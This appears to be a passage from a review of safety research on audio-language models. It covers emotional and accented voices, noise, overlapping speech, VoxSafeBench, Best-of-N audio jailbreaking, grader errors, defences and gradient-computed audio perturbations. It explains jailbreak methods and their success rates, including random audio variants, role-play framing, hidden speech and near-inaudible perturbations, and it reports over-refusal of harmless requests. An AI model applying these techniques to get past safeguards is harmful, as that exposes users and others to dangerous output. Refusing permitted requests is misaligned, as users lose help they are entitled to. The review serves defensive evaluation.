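### Emotion

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) controlled the voice more carefully. CosyVoice 2 read the AdvBench requests neutrally and in five emotions, each at three intensities, with the same speaker characteristics, which made 8,320 clips. At least three annotators listened to each clip, and the team remade it until the annotators all agreed on its emotion and intensity. GPT-4o then judged the answers of ten models.

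No single emotion drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of angry requests and 4.8% of disgusted ones. The smaller SALMONN gave the most unsafe answers to a neutral voice (34.2%) and the fewest to a fearful one (21.7%). MiniCPM-o's rate rose from 3.3% with a neutral voice to 8.0% with an angry one, almost entirely because of the most intense anger. At that level, it gave 88 unsafe answers to 520 requests, compared with 18 and 19 at the milder levels. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

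The results give little support for a general rule about which intensity is most dangerous. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is often medium, which had the highest rate of unsafe answers in five of the ten models, but usually by a small margin, such as 18 unsafe answers against 13 for Qwen2-Audio. The biggest swings were in MiniCPM-o at high intensity and the larger SALMONN at low intensity (88.1%, against 72.3% at medium).

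Because the words were fixed, the voice must have caused these differences, but not necessarily by conveying an emotion. The pace also changed, with disgusted clips lasting 8.4 seconds on average and fearful ones 7.0. The voices may also have confused the models. The smaller SALMONN refused angry requests least often, with 91.3% of its answers lacking a refusal phrase, yet GPT-4o judged 22.3% of its answers to them unsafe, close to the model's lowest share. The study didn't include harmless requests in the same voices, which could have shown whether a model was confused or complying.

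### Age, gender and persuasive delivery

Li and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tested four open models with 70 speaking styles, which combined seven emotions, five age groups and two genders. With the words fixed, the attack success rate was 13.3% higher on average for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3% higher for male voices than for female ones (they seem to mean percentage points). They infer that models are more vulnerable to low-pitched voices. Hughes and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested a range of pitches, so the cause may be another difference between the synthetic voices, such as clarity.

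Their full attack adds two more steps. GPT-4 rewords each request in an emotional style, and a small network learns which style to choose for which request. The attack success rates below, in per cent, allow three tries per request:

| Spoken version | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, plain synthetic speech | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional rewording added | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
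| Random emotion, age and gender of voice added | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Learned choice of style added | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

Rewording raised success more than random voices did on the two Qwen models, while on Ultravox the voice accounted for most of the increase. Rewording also raised success for typed requests, from 0–1.5% to 4.1–12.1%. The learned choice produced the largest gains on the Qwen models, but it picks the emotion for both the words and the voice, so their separate effects can't be determined. The test set was also small, at 50 requests with five repeats.

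*Now You Hear Me* makes the strongest claim for delivery, reporting that persuasive voices raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 87.00% to 96.33% on JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests. The attack rewrote each request over 30 rounds, and the persuasive version kept whichever delivery scored best in each round. The final wording could therefore differ between the versions with and without persuasive voices. Picking the best of several deliveries also raises the success rate even when the differences between them are due to chance. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the same change lowered the rate from 80% to 73%.

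Other tests in the paper keep the words fixed and change only how they are spoken. When harmful requests from JailbreakBench were wrapped in a story, GPT-4o Realtime gave unsafe answers to 47.3% of them in a neutral voice and to between 56.3% and 66.7% in five persuasive styles. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 88.0% in the neutral voice and no more than 88.3% in any style. Without the story, an urgent voice raised GPT-4o Realtime's rate from 1.0% to 1.6% and Gemini's from 4.3% to 5.6%. On 300 requests, those increases amount to about two more unsafe answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four more from Gemini. Delivery seems to have made little difference except on GPT-4o Realtime when the story had already weakened its refusals. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are unreliable because the paper gives its neutral-voice rate on AdvBench as 56.2% in one table and 80.3% in another.

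### Sounds beside the request

A tester can also keep the request unchanged and vary the audio that accompanies it. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) typed 350 harmful questions and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. Because the questions were text, the audio couldn't make any word harder to recognise.

Even meaningless sound changed the models' behaviour. Yang and colleagues asked each question five times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Qwen-Audio's success rate without audio was 19.7%, and the largest shift from adding meaningless sound was a rise of 32.58 percentage points. Random noise affected all four open models they tested, while silence mattered mainly for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. Adding noise to a question also moved the models' internal states to a different region, where Yang and colleagues suggest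 safety training is less dependable. A voice could have a similar effect without the model understanding anything about the speaker.

Placing speech under other speech is a different test, because the hidden words carry their own request. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed harmful requests beneath harmless ones in 552 clips. The eight model variants they tested gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 14% of the clips. To find out whether the overlap was responsible, they also asked each hidden request alone and calculated the share of unsafe answers that concerned requests the model then handled safely. This "conversion" rate was 81.6% for Kimi-Audio and 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Despite the different rates, the overlap got past both models' refusals equally often, in only 31 clips each, or 5.6% of the total.

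### VoxSafeBench: harmless words, risky speaker

Overlapping speech is one of 22 tasks in VoxSafeBench, which covers safety, fairness and privacy with 26,372 items in English and Chinese. In Tier 1, the risk is in the words, and each item comes as text, clean speech and "diverse" speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes over background noise. In Tier 2, the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker or the scene. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, someone with slurred speech wants directions for driving home, or an adult asks about gory films while a child is audible in the room.

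Wang and colleagues took several steps to make Tier 2 failures interpretable:

- A text model and a human reviewer confirmed that each transcript was harmless by itself.
- A standard reminder told the models that the voice and background might matter, without naming the cue.
- Three text models answered the same requests with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child". The safest of the three served as a reference.
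- In a separate test, the speech-capable models answered a direct question about each clip, such as whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult.

A text model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the Tier 2 safety answers into direct answers, warnings that still gave help, refusals, and broken or generic answers. The safety awareness rate is the share of answers that warn or refuse and also mention the cue. Three human annotators and three model judges agreed well on 480 sampled answers, with a kappa of 0.78.

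The table shows how often models refused openly harmful English requests in text and in clean speech. For three Tier 2 cues, it also shows how often they recognised the cue when asked and how often they acted on it, in per cent. "Thinking" marks a variant that reasons before answering.

| Model | Harmful words refused, text / speech | Child speaking, recognised / acted on | Slurred speech, recognised / acted on | Child in background, recognised / acted on |
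|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 / 98.5 | 1.3 / 0.3 | 72.4 / 1.4 | 43.0 / 1.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 / 94.3 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 6.1 / 11.3 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 / 95.3 | 9.5 / 2.0 | 28.6 / 11.3 | 33.3 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 / 98.2 | 90.0 / 0.5 | 61.2 / 12.6 | 91.5 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 / 98.4 | 92.0 / 18.5 | 81.6 / 25.9 | 96.0 / 49.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio | no text test / 97.0 | 57.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 2.7 | 39.1 / 0.0 |
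| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 92.2 | 87.4 / 49.3 | 90.0 / 40.3 | 64.0 / 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 / 92.1 | 83.1 / 39.5 | 92.5 / 76.1 | 84.5 / 42.5 |

Models refused requests with harmful wording about as often in speech as in text, though Gemini 3 Pro refused them more often in speech. On Tier 2, Qwen3-Omni recognised nine in ten of the children's voices when asked, but took the child into account in only one answer in 200. Wang and colleagues call this failure the speech grounding gap, where a model can identify a cue when asked and responds properly when the cue is written, but doesn't act on it when it is only audible.

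Two models have published figures for all three conditions. With a child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro's safety awareness rate was 39.5% from audio alone and 85.0% once the words "The speaker is a child" were added. The same sentence raised the rate for the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni from 18.5% to 58.0%. Anger was an exception: even when the anger was stated in words, Gemini 3 Pro reached only 32.0%, compared with 88.8% for the text reference. It mostly failed to give the expected response, which was to calm the speaker down before explaining how to use a sharp knife.

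The recognition scores may be misleading. Kimi-Audio could score 1.3% on a child-or-adult question only if nearly all the clips contained a child and it nearly always answered "adult". A model that nearly always answered "child" would score close to 100% without detecting anything. For unsafe background scenes, Wang and colleagues added harmless counterparts to rule out models giving the same answer every time, and found 46.9% accuracy on the unsafe scenes and 90.8% on the harmless ones. The test with children's voices seems to lack such a check. The improvement from writing the cue out is better evidence for the gap because it doesn't depend on these scores.

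A low safety awareness rate also doesn't always mean the model gave risky help. GPT-4o Audio answered all of the children's requests directly, while Kimi-Audio answered only a third of them directly, and most of its other answers were generic or broken.

Most of the speech is synthetic, so Wang and colleagues had three adults re-record the scripts for several cues: emotion, a child in the background, unsafe background content and bystanders. The re-recordings did not include children's voices or slurred speech. Average awareness changed by at most 3.2 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

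In the privacy tasks, bystanders could be heard, so the conversation wasn't private. Gemini 3 Pro took this into account in 94.3% of its answers, usually by warning the user and then answering, while GPT-4o Audio did so in 8.3%. In Tier 1, Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse with speech than with text on both fairness and privacy. When asked in English to compare the competence of two people who differed only in a label such as race or gender, it stayed neutral in 69.3% of cases with text and 53.2% with speech. When asked to repeat, format or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords, it disclosed them in 23.9% of cases with text and 77.7% with clean speech. The benchmark counts any repetition as a leak, which is strict for a voice assistant that may need to read a number back to its owner.

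To combine measures with different scales, Wang and colleagues convert each result x to

$$z = 100 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{x - r}{o - r},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where r is the chance or worst value, o is the best one, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. An accuracy of 75% on a two-way question therefore becomes 50. Averaged over the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 47.1 and MiMo-Audio lowest with 23.7.

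### Whether speech is weaker than text

The attack studies generally describe models as more vulnerable to spoken requests than to written ones. Yang and colleagues have the clearest evidence, because they gave models the same questions as text and as audio, with nearly the same instructions. From text to audio, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five tries rose from 28.5% to 56.7% for Qwen2-Audio and from 44.0% to 77.2% for its predecessor. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose only from 0.4% to 1.8%.

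Much of the disagreement with VoxSafeBench arises because the teams tested different models. Qwen-Audio and SALMONN are early open models whose developers added audio to an existing text model, and Yang and colleagues think this extra training weakened the safety training. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 are much newer. Results varied even among older models. In the emotion study, four of the ten gave fewer unsafe answers to speech than to text. Speech and text drew unsafe answers about equally often when Roh and colleagues used plain English requests.

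Results for jailbreak wording are also mixed. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of English single-message jailbreaks as text and 47.7% as speech, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% as text and 63.3% as speech. Current models seem about as safe in speech as in text for direct requests in English, but with other wording, the difference depends on the model.

The attack studies find that a voice changes models' answers when it shouldn't, while VoxSafeBench finds that models often ignore a voice that should affect their answers. Both findings can be true. A model that ignores a child's voice when deciding whether to explain a power drill probably isn't recognising authority when it obeys a commanding voice. Misheard words, or the kind of internal shift that Yang and colleagues produced with noise, are more plausible explanations, though nobody has tested all of this on the same models.

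### What accents mean for ordinary users

Unlike an attacker, who can try many voices, an ordinary caller has only one. Roh and colleagues' results for natural accents give little reason to think that callers from Kenya or Singapore get more dangerous answers, since the 2.5% average is close to the 2.0% for American English. Most callers ask harmless questions, and for them the greater risks are that the model misunderstands or refuses. Neither that study nor VoxSafeBench reports how often models refuse harmless questions in each accent.

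Filtering a test set can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues discarded any clip for which Whisper's word error rate exceeded 5%, so a single wrong word removed any request shorter than 20 words. The filter removed 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, against 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese varieties. This helps separate safety from recognition, but it leaves out the speech that recognisers handle worst. A tester interested in users should keep those clips and report word error rate, attack success rate and benign refusal rate for each accent, using the same requests for every accent.

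A model may also judge people by their accents. In one VoxSafeBench task, two speakers say the same words in native and non-native accents, and the model has to say which is more likely to have committed a crime. Wang and colleagues ask each question twice with the speakers in swapped order, and compute

$$\text{net bias} = \frac{N_{\text{stereotype}} - N_{\text{counter}}}{N_{\text{stereotype}} + N_{\text{counter}} + N_{\text{neutral}}} \times 100\%$$

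A model that always chose the non-native speaker would score 100%, and one that stayed neutral would score 0%. With the same audio, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15.2% when the question was in English and 63.0% when it was in Chinese. GPT-4o Audio scored 3.6% in English and 1.4% in Chinese, neither distinguishable from chance. The format exaggerates the bias somewhat because it offers no neutral option. When Wang and colleagues added one across their voice-based fairness tasks, the average bias fell from 14.5% to 8.9%.

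A chain that passes on only a transcript would largely prevent this kind of bias, but it would also give the child instructions for the drill.

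## Trying many random variants and reading the success rate

An attacker can use a script to send thousands of versions of the same request, and only one of them needs to draw an unsafe answer. Best-of-N sampling measures how well a model withstands this. It gives far higher success rates than single changes to the audio, but much of the difference comes from the number of tries, so the rates are easy to misread.

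### How Best-of-N sampling works

Hughes and colleagues developed the method while testing speech-capable models, on which their single changes to the audio had mostly failed. They presented the final version at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

For each try, a program draws six random numbers, which set the speed, pitch and volume and the levels of background speech, noise and music. It applies all six changes to the recording, sends the result to the model and passes the written answer to GPT-4o for grading. If the grader marks the answer as unsafe, the program counts the request as broken and stops. Otherwise it draws six new numbers and tries again, up to a limit of N tries. One version of the candle-wax question might be slow with faint music behind it, and the next loud and high-pitched. Earlier answers don't affect later draws, unlike in the search program of Song and colleagues.

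The main audio test used recordings of people reading the 159 HarmBench requests aloud and allowed up to 7,200 tries per request. The attack success rate was 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o Realtime and 87% for DiVA. The paper's introduction gives 72% for GPT-4o Realtime, a difference of about one request. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are now historical.

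Some of these attempts would succeed without altering the audio, because the model chooses its words partly at random. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording up to 500 times. After 500 tries, randomly altered audio had succeeded on 3 times as many requests as unaltered audio on GPT-4o Realtime, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini Pro. When they repeated one fixed set of changes, the success rate still rose with the number of tries, but much more slowly than with new random changes on each try, so the variety seems to matter more than the distortion itself.

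Work on text shows that resending the same prompt can greatly raise the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used 160 written prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, had answered 31% of them on a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times, unchanged but with the model's randomness turned up, it answered 83% of them at least once. The best of the 17 methods, also with about 50 tries, had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Many of the prompts were not really harmful, which inflates all of these figures, but testers who don't measure this baseline can easily credit an attack with the effect of repetition.

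### The arithmetic of many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
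| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% | 51% |

A request that draws an unsafe answer once in 10,000 tries has about an even chance of being counted as "broken" at N = 7,200. An attack can therefore reach a 71% success rate at that limit even if the model refuses nearly every time. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 combinations of changes to each of the 159 requests. Judging by the size of the data set they built from the results, only about 1% of those roughly 76,000 recordings succeeded.

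A success rate means very little without the number of tries. The rate for a single try is closer to what an ordinary caller would encounter, while the rate at 7,200 tries shows what a patient attacker with automated access could achieve.

### Forecasting larger attacks

Averaged over all requests, the success rate at N tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{attack success rate}) = a N^{-b}$$

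Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Suppose b is 0.3 and the success rate is 50% after 1,000 tries. Making ten times as many tries multiplies the left-hand side by 10^(−0.3), or about a half, which raises the success rate to 71%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the rate at 7,200. For audio, the forecasts missed by 2.5 percentage points on average. Across text, images and audio, the forecasts tended to be too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

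The fit is puzzling because the chance that every try at a single request fails should decay exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each try, rather than follow a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data and traced the power law to differences between requests. If three requests have success chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per try, their average success rate is 25% after 10 tries, 58% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in tries makes success likely on about one more request, so the average climbs slowly even though the chance of failure on each request falls exponentially.

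More precisely, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests with a very small p behaves like

$$f(p) \propto p^{\,b-1}$$

Without such a tail of hard requests, the success rate does not follow a power law. The text model Llama 3 8B gave an unsafe answer to every request within the limit, and the success rate against it rose faster than any power law.

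The forecast thus depends on the hardest requests in the collection as well as on the model, and removing those requests would change the curve. It also can't show that every request will eventually succeed, which Hughes and colleagues suggest may happen. If a request fails on all 7,200 tries, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per try is below about 1 in 2,400. The true chance might be 1 in 10,000 or zero.

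In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so b grows slowly with N. When he fitted this model to at most 100 variants of each request, it predicted success rates at up to 10,000. He tested five text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, adding noise to the word vectors and changing individual characters, so it remains an open question whether the same curve fits audio. The power law and Biroli's model differ little over a tenfold forecast like that of Hughes and colleagues, but their forecasts for a million tries could differ greatly.

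### Luck or a real weakness

Biroli also separates two kinds of repetition that a success rate usually mixes: sending N different variants, and collecting M answers to each one. If p is the chance for a given request and variant, then

$$\text{success}(N,M) = \Big\langle\, 1 - \big[\,\langle (1-p)^M \rangle_{\text{variants}}\,\big]^N \Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

where angle brackets denote an average. The distinction matters for understanding what Best-of-N sampling has found. Imagine one request for which every variant has a 2% chance, and another for which one variant in ten has a 20% chance and the rest have none. With 50 different variants and one answer to each, both requests break 64% of the time. With one random variant and 50 answers, the first still breaks 64% of the time but the second only 10%. In the first case the sound is irrelevant and the attacker is simply rolling dice,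 while in the second some recordings have a real advantage. A curve of success against N cannot tell the two apart, but replaying the successful recordings can.

Hughes and colleagues took each recording that had drawn an unsafe answer from Gemini Flash and sent it to the model another 200 times. On average, a recording drew an unsafe answer again in 15% of the replays, but the median was only about 2%. A typical "successful" recording therefore fails about 98% of the time, and the tester found it by luck.

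But luck isn't the whole explanation, because small edits to the same recordings lowered the rate a great deal:

| Version sent to Gemini Flash | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| The successful recording, replayed | 14.57% |
| The same changes applied again, with a result that sounds identical | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request | 2.45% |
| Request 10% faster before the other changes | About a tenth of the original rate |

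The edited recordings did not do as well as the originals, so some versions of a request have a better chance than others. The strangest result is in the second row, where the attack's success rate fell by a third after a change no listener could hear. The speed-changing software is slightly random, so applying the same settings twice produces files in which more than half of the samples differ a little.

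Hughes and colleagues found no rule in the recordings for predicting which settings would work. None of the 480 combinations worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. When they searched for a combination that would work on every request, the best one worked on 5% with Flash and 8% with Pro. They also trained a classifier to predict success from the six settings and an encoding of the original recording. It scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and only 0.68 without the encoding.

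The weakness therefore seems real, but no particular speed or noise level causes it. Tiny changes in the input alter the model's answer, and occasionally the change is enough for the attack to succeed. Filtering out fast speech or background music would probably achieve little. Lowering the chance of success per try would help more, since cutting every p to a tenth means the attacker has to send about ten times as many recordings for the same result.

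The content of a request predicted how hard it was to get past the model better than its sound did. With human voices, requests that were hard to get past Gemini Flash also tended to be hard to get past Gemini Pro, with a correlation of 0.58. Wording mattered even more. Hughes and colleagues began each request with a spoken preamble that another model had designed to weaken refusals, and the attack reached the same 59% success rate on Gemini Pro after 31 tries instead of 6,000.

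### The grader's mistakes also add up

The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe answer, but the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. After 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.63$$

so the tester would report a 63% attack success rate for a perfectly safe model. At 7,200 tries the figure would be 99.9%. To keep false alarms below 5% of requests at that limit, the judge could make at most one mistake in about 140,000 safe answers. Nobody can establish such a low error rate by checking a few hundred answers by hand. In practice mistakes cluster, because a judge may stumble over one kind of answer again and again and never over a plain refusal. This makes the total hard to predict from the average error rate.

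Hughes and colleagues screened the flagged answers for false alarms in two stages. Their program ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that merely restated the request, and answers containing phrases typical of a model trying to decipher a garbled message. People then reviewed the rest and rejected 2% of the flags for GPT-4o Realtime, 14% for Gemini Flash and 11% for Gemini Pro. Hughes and colleagues call these false-positive rates, but they must be shares of the flagged answers, because a judge that wrongly flagged 14% of all safe answers would stop the search on almost every request within 50 tries. Some false alarms came from Gemini describing or transcribing the audio instead of answering it, which a text-only judge can mistake for harmful content.

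Manual review may make the published rates a little low. The search has already stopped by the time a reviewer rejects an answer, so the request counts as unbroken even though it had tries left. On Gemini Flash this would have affected about 18 of the 159 requests, some of which might have broken with more tries.

Without the review, the success rates could have been much too high. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of text models, researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed. In the case they highlight, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least.

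They propose continuing past the first flag and collecting several flagged answers for each request. If each flag had a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others, five flagged answers would include at least one that was actually unsafe 83% of the time. But flags on the same request often share the same mistake, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Someone also still has to measure how often the flags are right.

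### Twenty tries on ten open models

Few testers can run thousands of tries per request. In their 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues made at most 20 tries per request on ten open models, including Qwen3-Omni, two Voxtral models and Audio Flamingo 3. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser.

Three of their attacks reword the request and get one try each. The "literal attack" is a typical written jailbreak read aloud, narrative framing turns the request into a role-play, and content dilution hides the request among harmless tasks. The other two use Best-of-N sampling with 20 tries each, starting with the unaltered recording. One varies the voice, including its language, accent, emotion, age, gender and pace. The other varies the signal, with changes to speed, pitch, loudness, noise, echo, compression and silence.

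The table gives average attack success rates and, in the last row, the benign refusal rate. VoiceShield is a small classifier based on Whisper that screens the audio before the model receives it. The defensive prompt instructs the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The last column gives the average time per request without a defence, including the time spent preparing the audio and getting the judge's verdict.

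| Attack | Tries | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 s |
| Literal attack | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 s |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 s |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 s |
| Voice variants | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 s |
| Signal variants | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 s |
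| *Harmless requests refused* | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

Feng and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word at every step, so the same recording should nearly always get the same answer. This removes most of the chance variation in the answers that complicates the results of Hughes and colleagues. When 20 variants succeed on more requests than the plain recording does, the changes to the audio are the likely cause.

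False alarms are also a smaller concern with 20 tries, but they still matter. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would make 18% of requests look broken after 20 tries. The judge here agreed well with human annotators (kappa of 0.86), but that check covered only about 360 answers, too few to rule out a 1% error rate. On Qwen3-Omni, however, the signal variants broke only one request in 100, so the judge must have wrongly flagged very few of the nearly 2,000 answers. It may still make more mistakes with models that give confused replies instead of clear refusals.

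### Whether the comparison is fair

Feng and colleagues conclude that voice variants reveal the worst-case weakness in audio, while narrative framing is the more practical threat because it takes less time. The table compares the best of twenty tries with a single try, so it supports this conclusion less than it seems to.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier study of text attacks for the same mismatch. Its researchers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they tried their own method 392 times per prompt and the rival once. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

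A rough calculation shows that narrative framing would need very little success on further tries to reverse this ranking. It fails on its first try in 62.4% of cases. To match the voice variants, 19 more role-plays would have to succeed in about 13% of those remaining cases, which requires a chance of only 0.75% per try. Different role-plays would very probably do better than that. Even if both attacks were given equal time, an attacker could try six role-plays while the voice attack runs once. The average attack success rate of 24.5% quoted earlier for this study has a related flaw, because it pools attacks given one try with attacks given twenty and counts the plain request as an attack.

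The comparison between voice and signal variants is fairer in this respect, because both have 20 tries. But the voice variants also change the language. Only 283 of the 2,000 voice recordings are in English, and 100 of those are the unaltered originals. The other 1,717 are machine translations into nine languages. In the study by Roh and colleagues, German speech drew about six times as many unsafe answers as English speech, so translation alone could account for much of the 45.8%.

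The results for individual models show the same pattern. Signal variants, which keep the English words, worked mainly on models that already answered some plain harmful requests. On Audio Flamingo 3, they raised the success rate from 22% to 62%. On three models that answered none or one of the 100 plain requests (Qwen3-Omni, Fun-Audio-Chat and DeSTA2.5-Audio), signal variants succeeded on only one to three requests, while voice variants succeeded on 24, 44 and 32 respectively. The change of language in the voice set is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though accent and emotion could contribute too. To separate these effects, a tester could compare 20 English voices with one neutral voice speaking 20 translations, or as many as the synthesiser supports.

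Poor audio is an unlikely explanation. Feng and colleagues transcribed the variants with Whisper and remade any whose word error rate was too high, which for English meant above 25%. In a trial of 160 signal variants, the average rate was 1.9%.

### What the two defences cost

VoiceShield nearly eliminated the literal attack but barely affected the voice variants, again partly because of the number of tries. To protect a request, the filter has to catch every variant that would have worked. If three would have worked and it catches each independently with a 40% chance, the chance that it stops all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. A filter that helps against single attempts can therefore provide almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

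The filter also blocks harmless requests. The larger Voxtral model refused one of the 100 harmless requests without the filter, while 14 went unanswered with it. The filter takes only 0.14 seconds. For requests that all ten models rejected, whether harmful or harmless, it cut the average response time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the model.

The defensive prompt worked better against both kinds of variants, but it led to refusals of nearly half of the harmless requests. These requests touch on sensitive subjects (one asks for a story about a character who uses heroin), so requests on everyday topics would presumably be refused less often. The results also varied widely between models. On MiDashengLM, the prompt cut the success rate of voice variants from 60% to 23% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the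 success rate of voice variants from 55% to 1%, but refusals rose from 6% to 53%. On the smaller MOSS-Audio model, the success rate of voice variants rose from 12% to 22% with the prompt.

Answers seemed to arrive faster with the prompt, in an average of 4.5 seconds instead of 6.3, but that average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered. Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only in the default voice, so their results can't rule out that a caller with a strong accent or a noisy line might be refused more often.

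## Perturbations computed against a particular model

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which change to the audio would help, rather than trying random changes until one works, as in best-of-N sampling. The result is a computed perturbation, a small change to the waveform that makes the model more likely to give an answer chosen in advance. For example, a tester could add a faint, computed hiss to a recording of the candle-wax question to make the model reply "I can't hear any audio."

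### The optimisation problem

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p_M(t \mid x+\delta,\, c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation, with one value δᵢ for each sample. The target text is t, and c is everything else in the input, such as a typed question. p_M is the probability that the model M answers with t, so minimising its negative logarithm makes t as likely as possible. ε is the most that any sample can change, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1.

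A program solves this in many small steps, each time moving δ in the direction that makes t more likely and trimming any value that exceeds the cap. The direction comes from the gradient, which gives the effect of slightly raising each sample, so a four-second clip at 16 kHz has a gradient of 64,000 numbers. A tester who has the model's weights can compute all of them in one backward pass through the network. Without the weights, the tester could change one sample at a time, but each step would take about 64,000 queries, and the service would have to return probabilities as well as answers.

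Earlier attacks on speech recognisers used this method. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made a recogniser transcribe perturbed recordings as sentences of their choice, and others later made the perturbations harder to hear (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, *I am bad*, 2025). Related attacks hid spoken commands in noise that people couldn't understand, but these often depended on white-box knowledge of one model (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, 2019). An attack on a recogniser could change only the transcript, whereas a speech-capable model can produce any text, including a command to an email program.

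### How audible the change is

The cap ε is only a rough guide to how audible the perturbation is. A cap of 0.01 keeps the perturbation 40 dB below the loudest level the file can hold, but a listener may still hear it as a hiss in the pauses.

At each frequency, human hearing has a threshold below which a sound is inaudible. A loud sound raises the threshold for similar frequencies while it lasts and for a moment afterwards, an effect called masking. A program can hide a perturbation by estimating the raised threshold throughout the recording and keeping the perturbation below it. The perturbation can be fairly strong during a loud vowel but must almost vanish in a pause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not test this technique in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* because earlier work had found that simple filters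 remove such perturbations.

Gupta and colleagues used the weights of the smaller version of SALMONN to test several caps on the size of the perturbation. They computed sounds that made the model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences, then combined each sound with typed requests that the model normally declines. Mixtral, a text model, labelled the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. With a recording of a boy asking about the highest mountain, the attack success rate was 33.3% without a cap and 56.7% with a cap of 0.001, at which they say the noise is inaudible. Any perturbation that fits under a tight cap is also allowed without one, so this difference probably comes from the search rather than from an advantage of quiet sounds. The 56.7% is also far above the average for all their capped runs, which was 17.7%. Random noise scored 8%.

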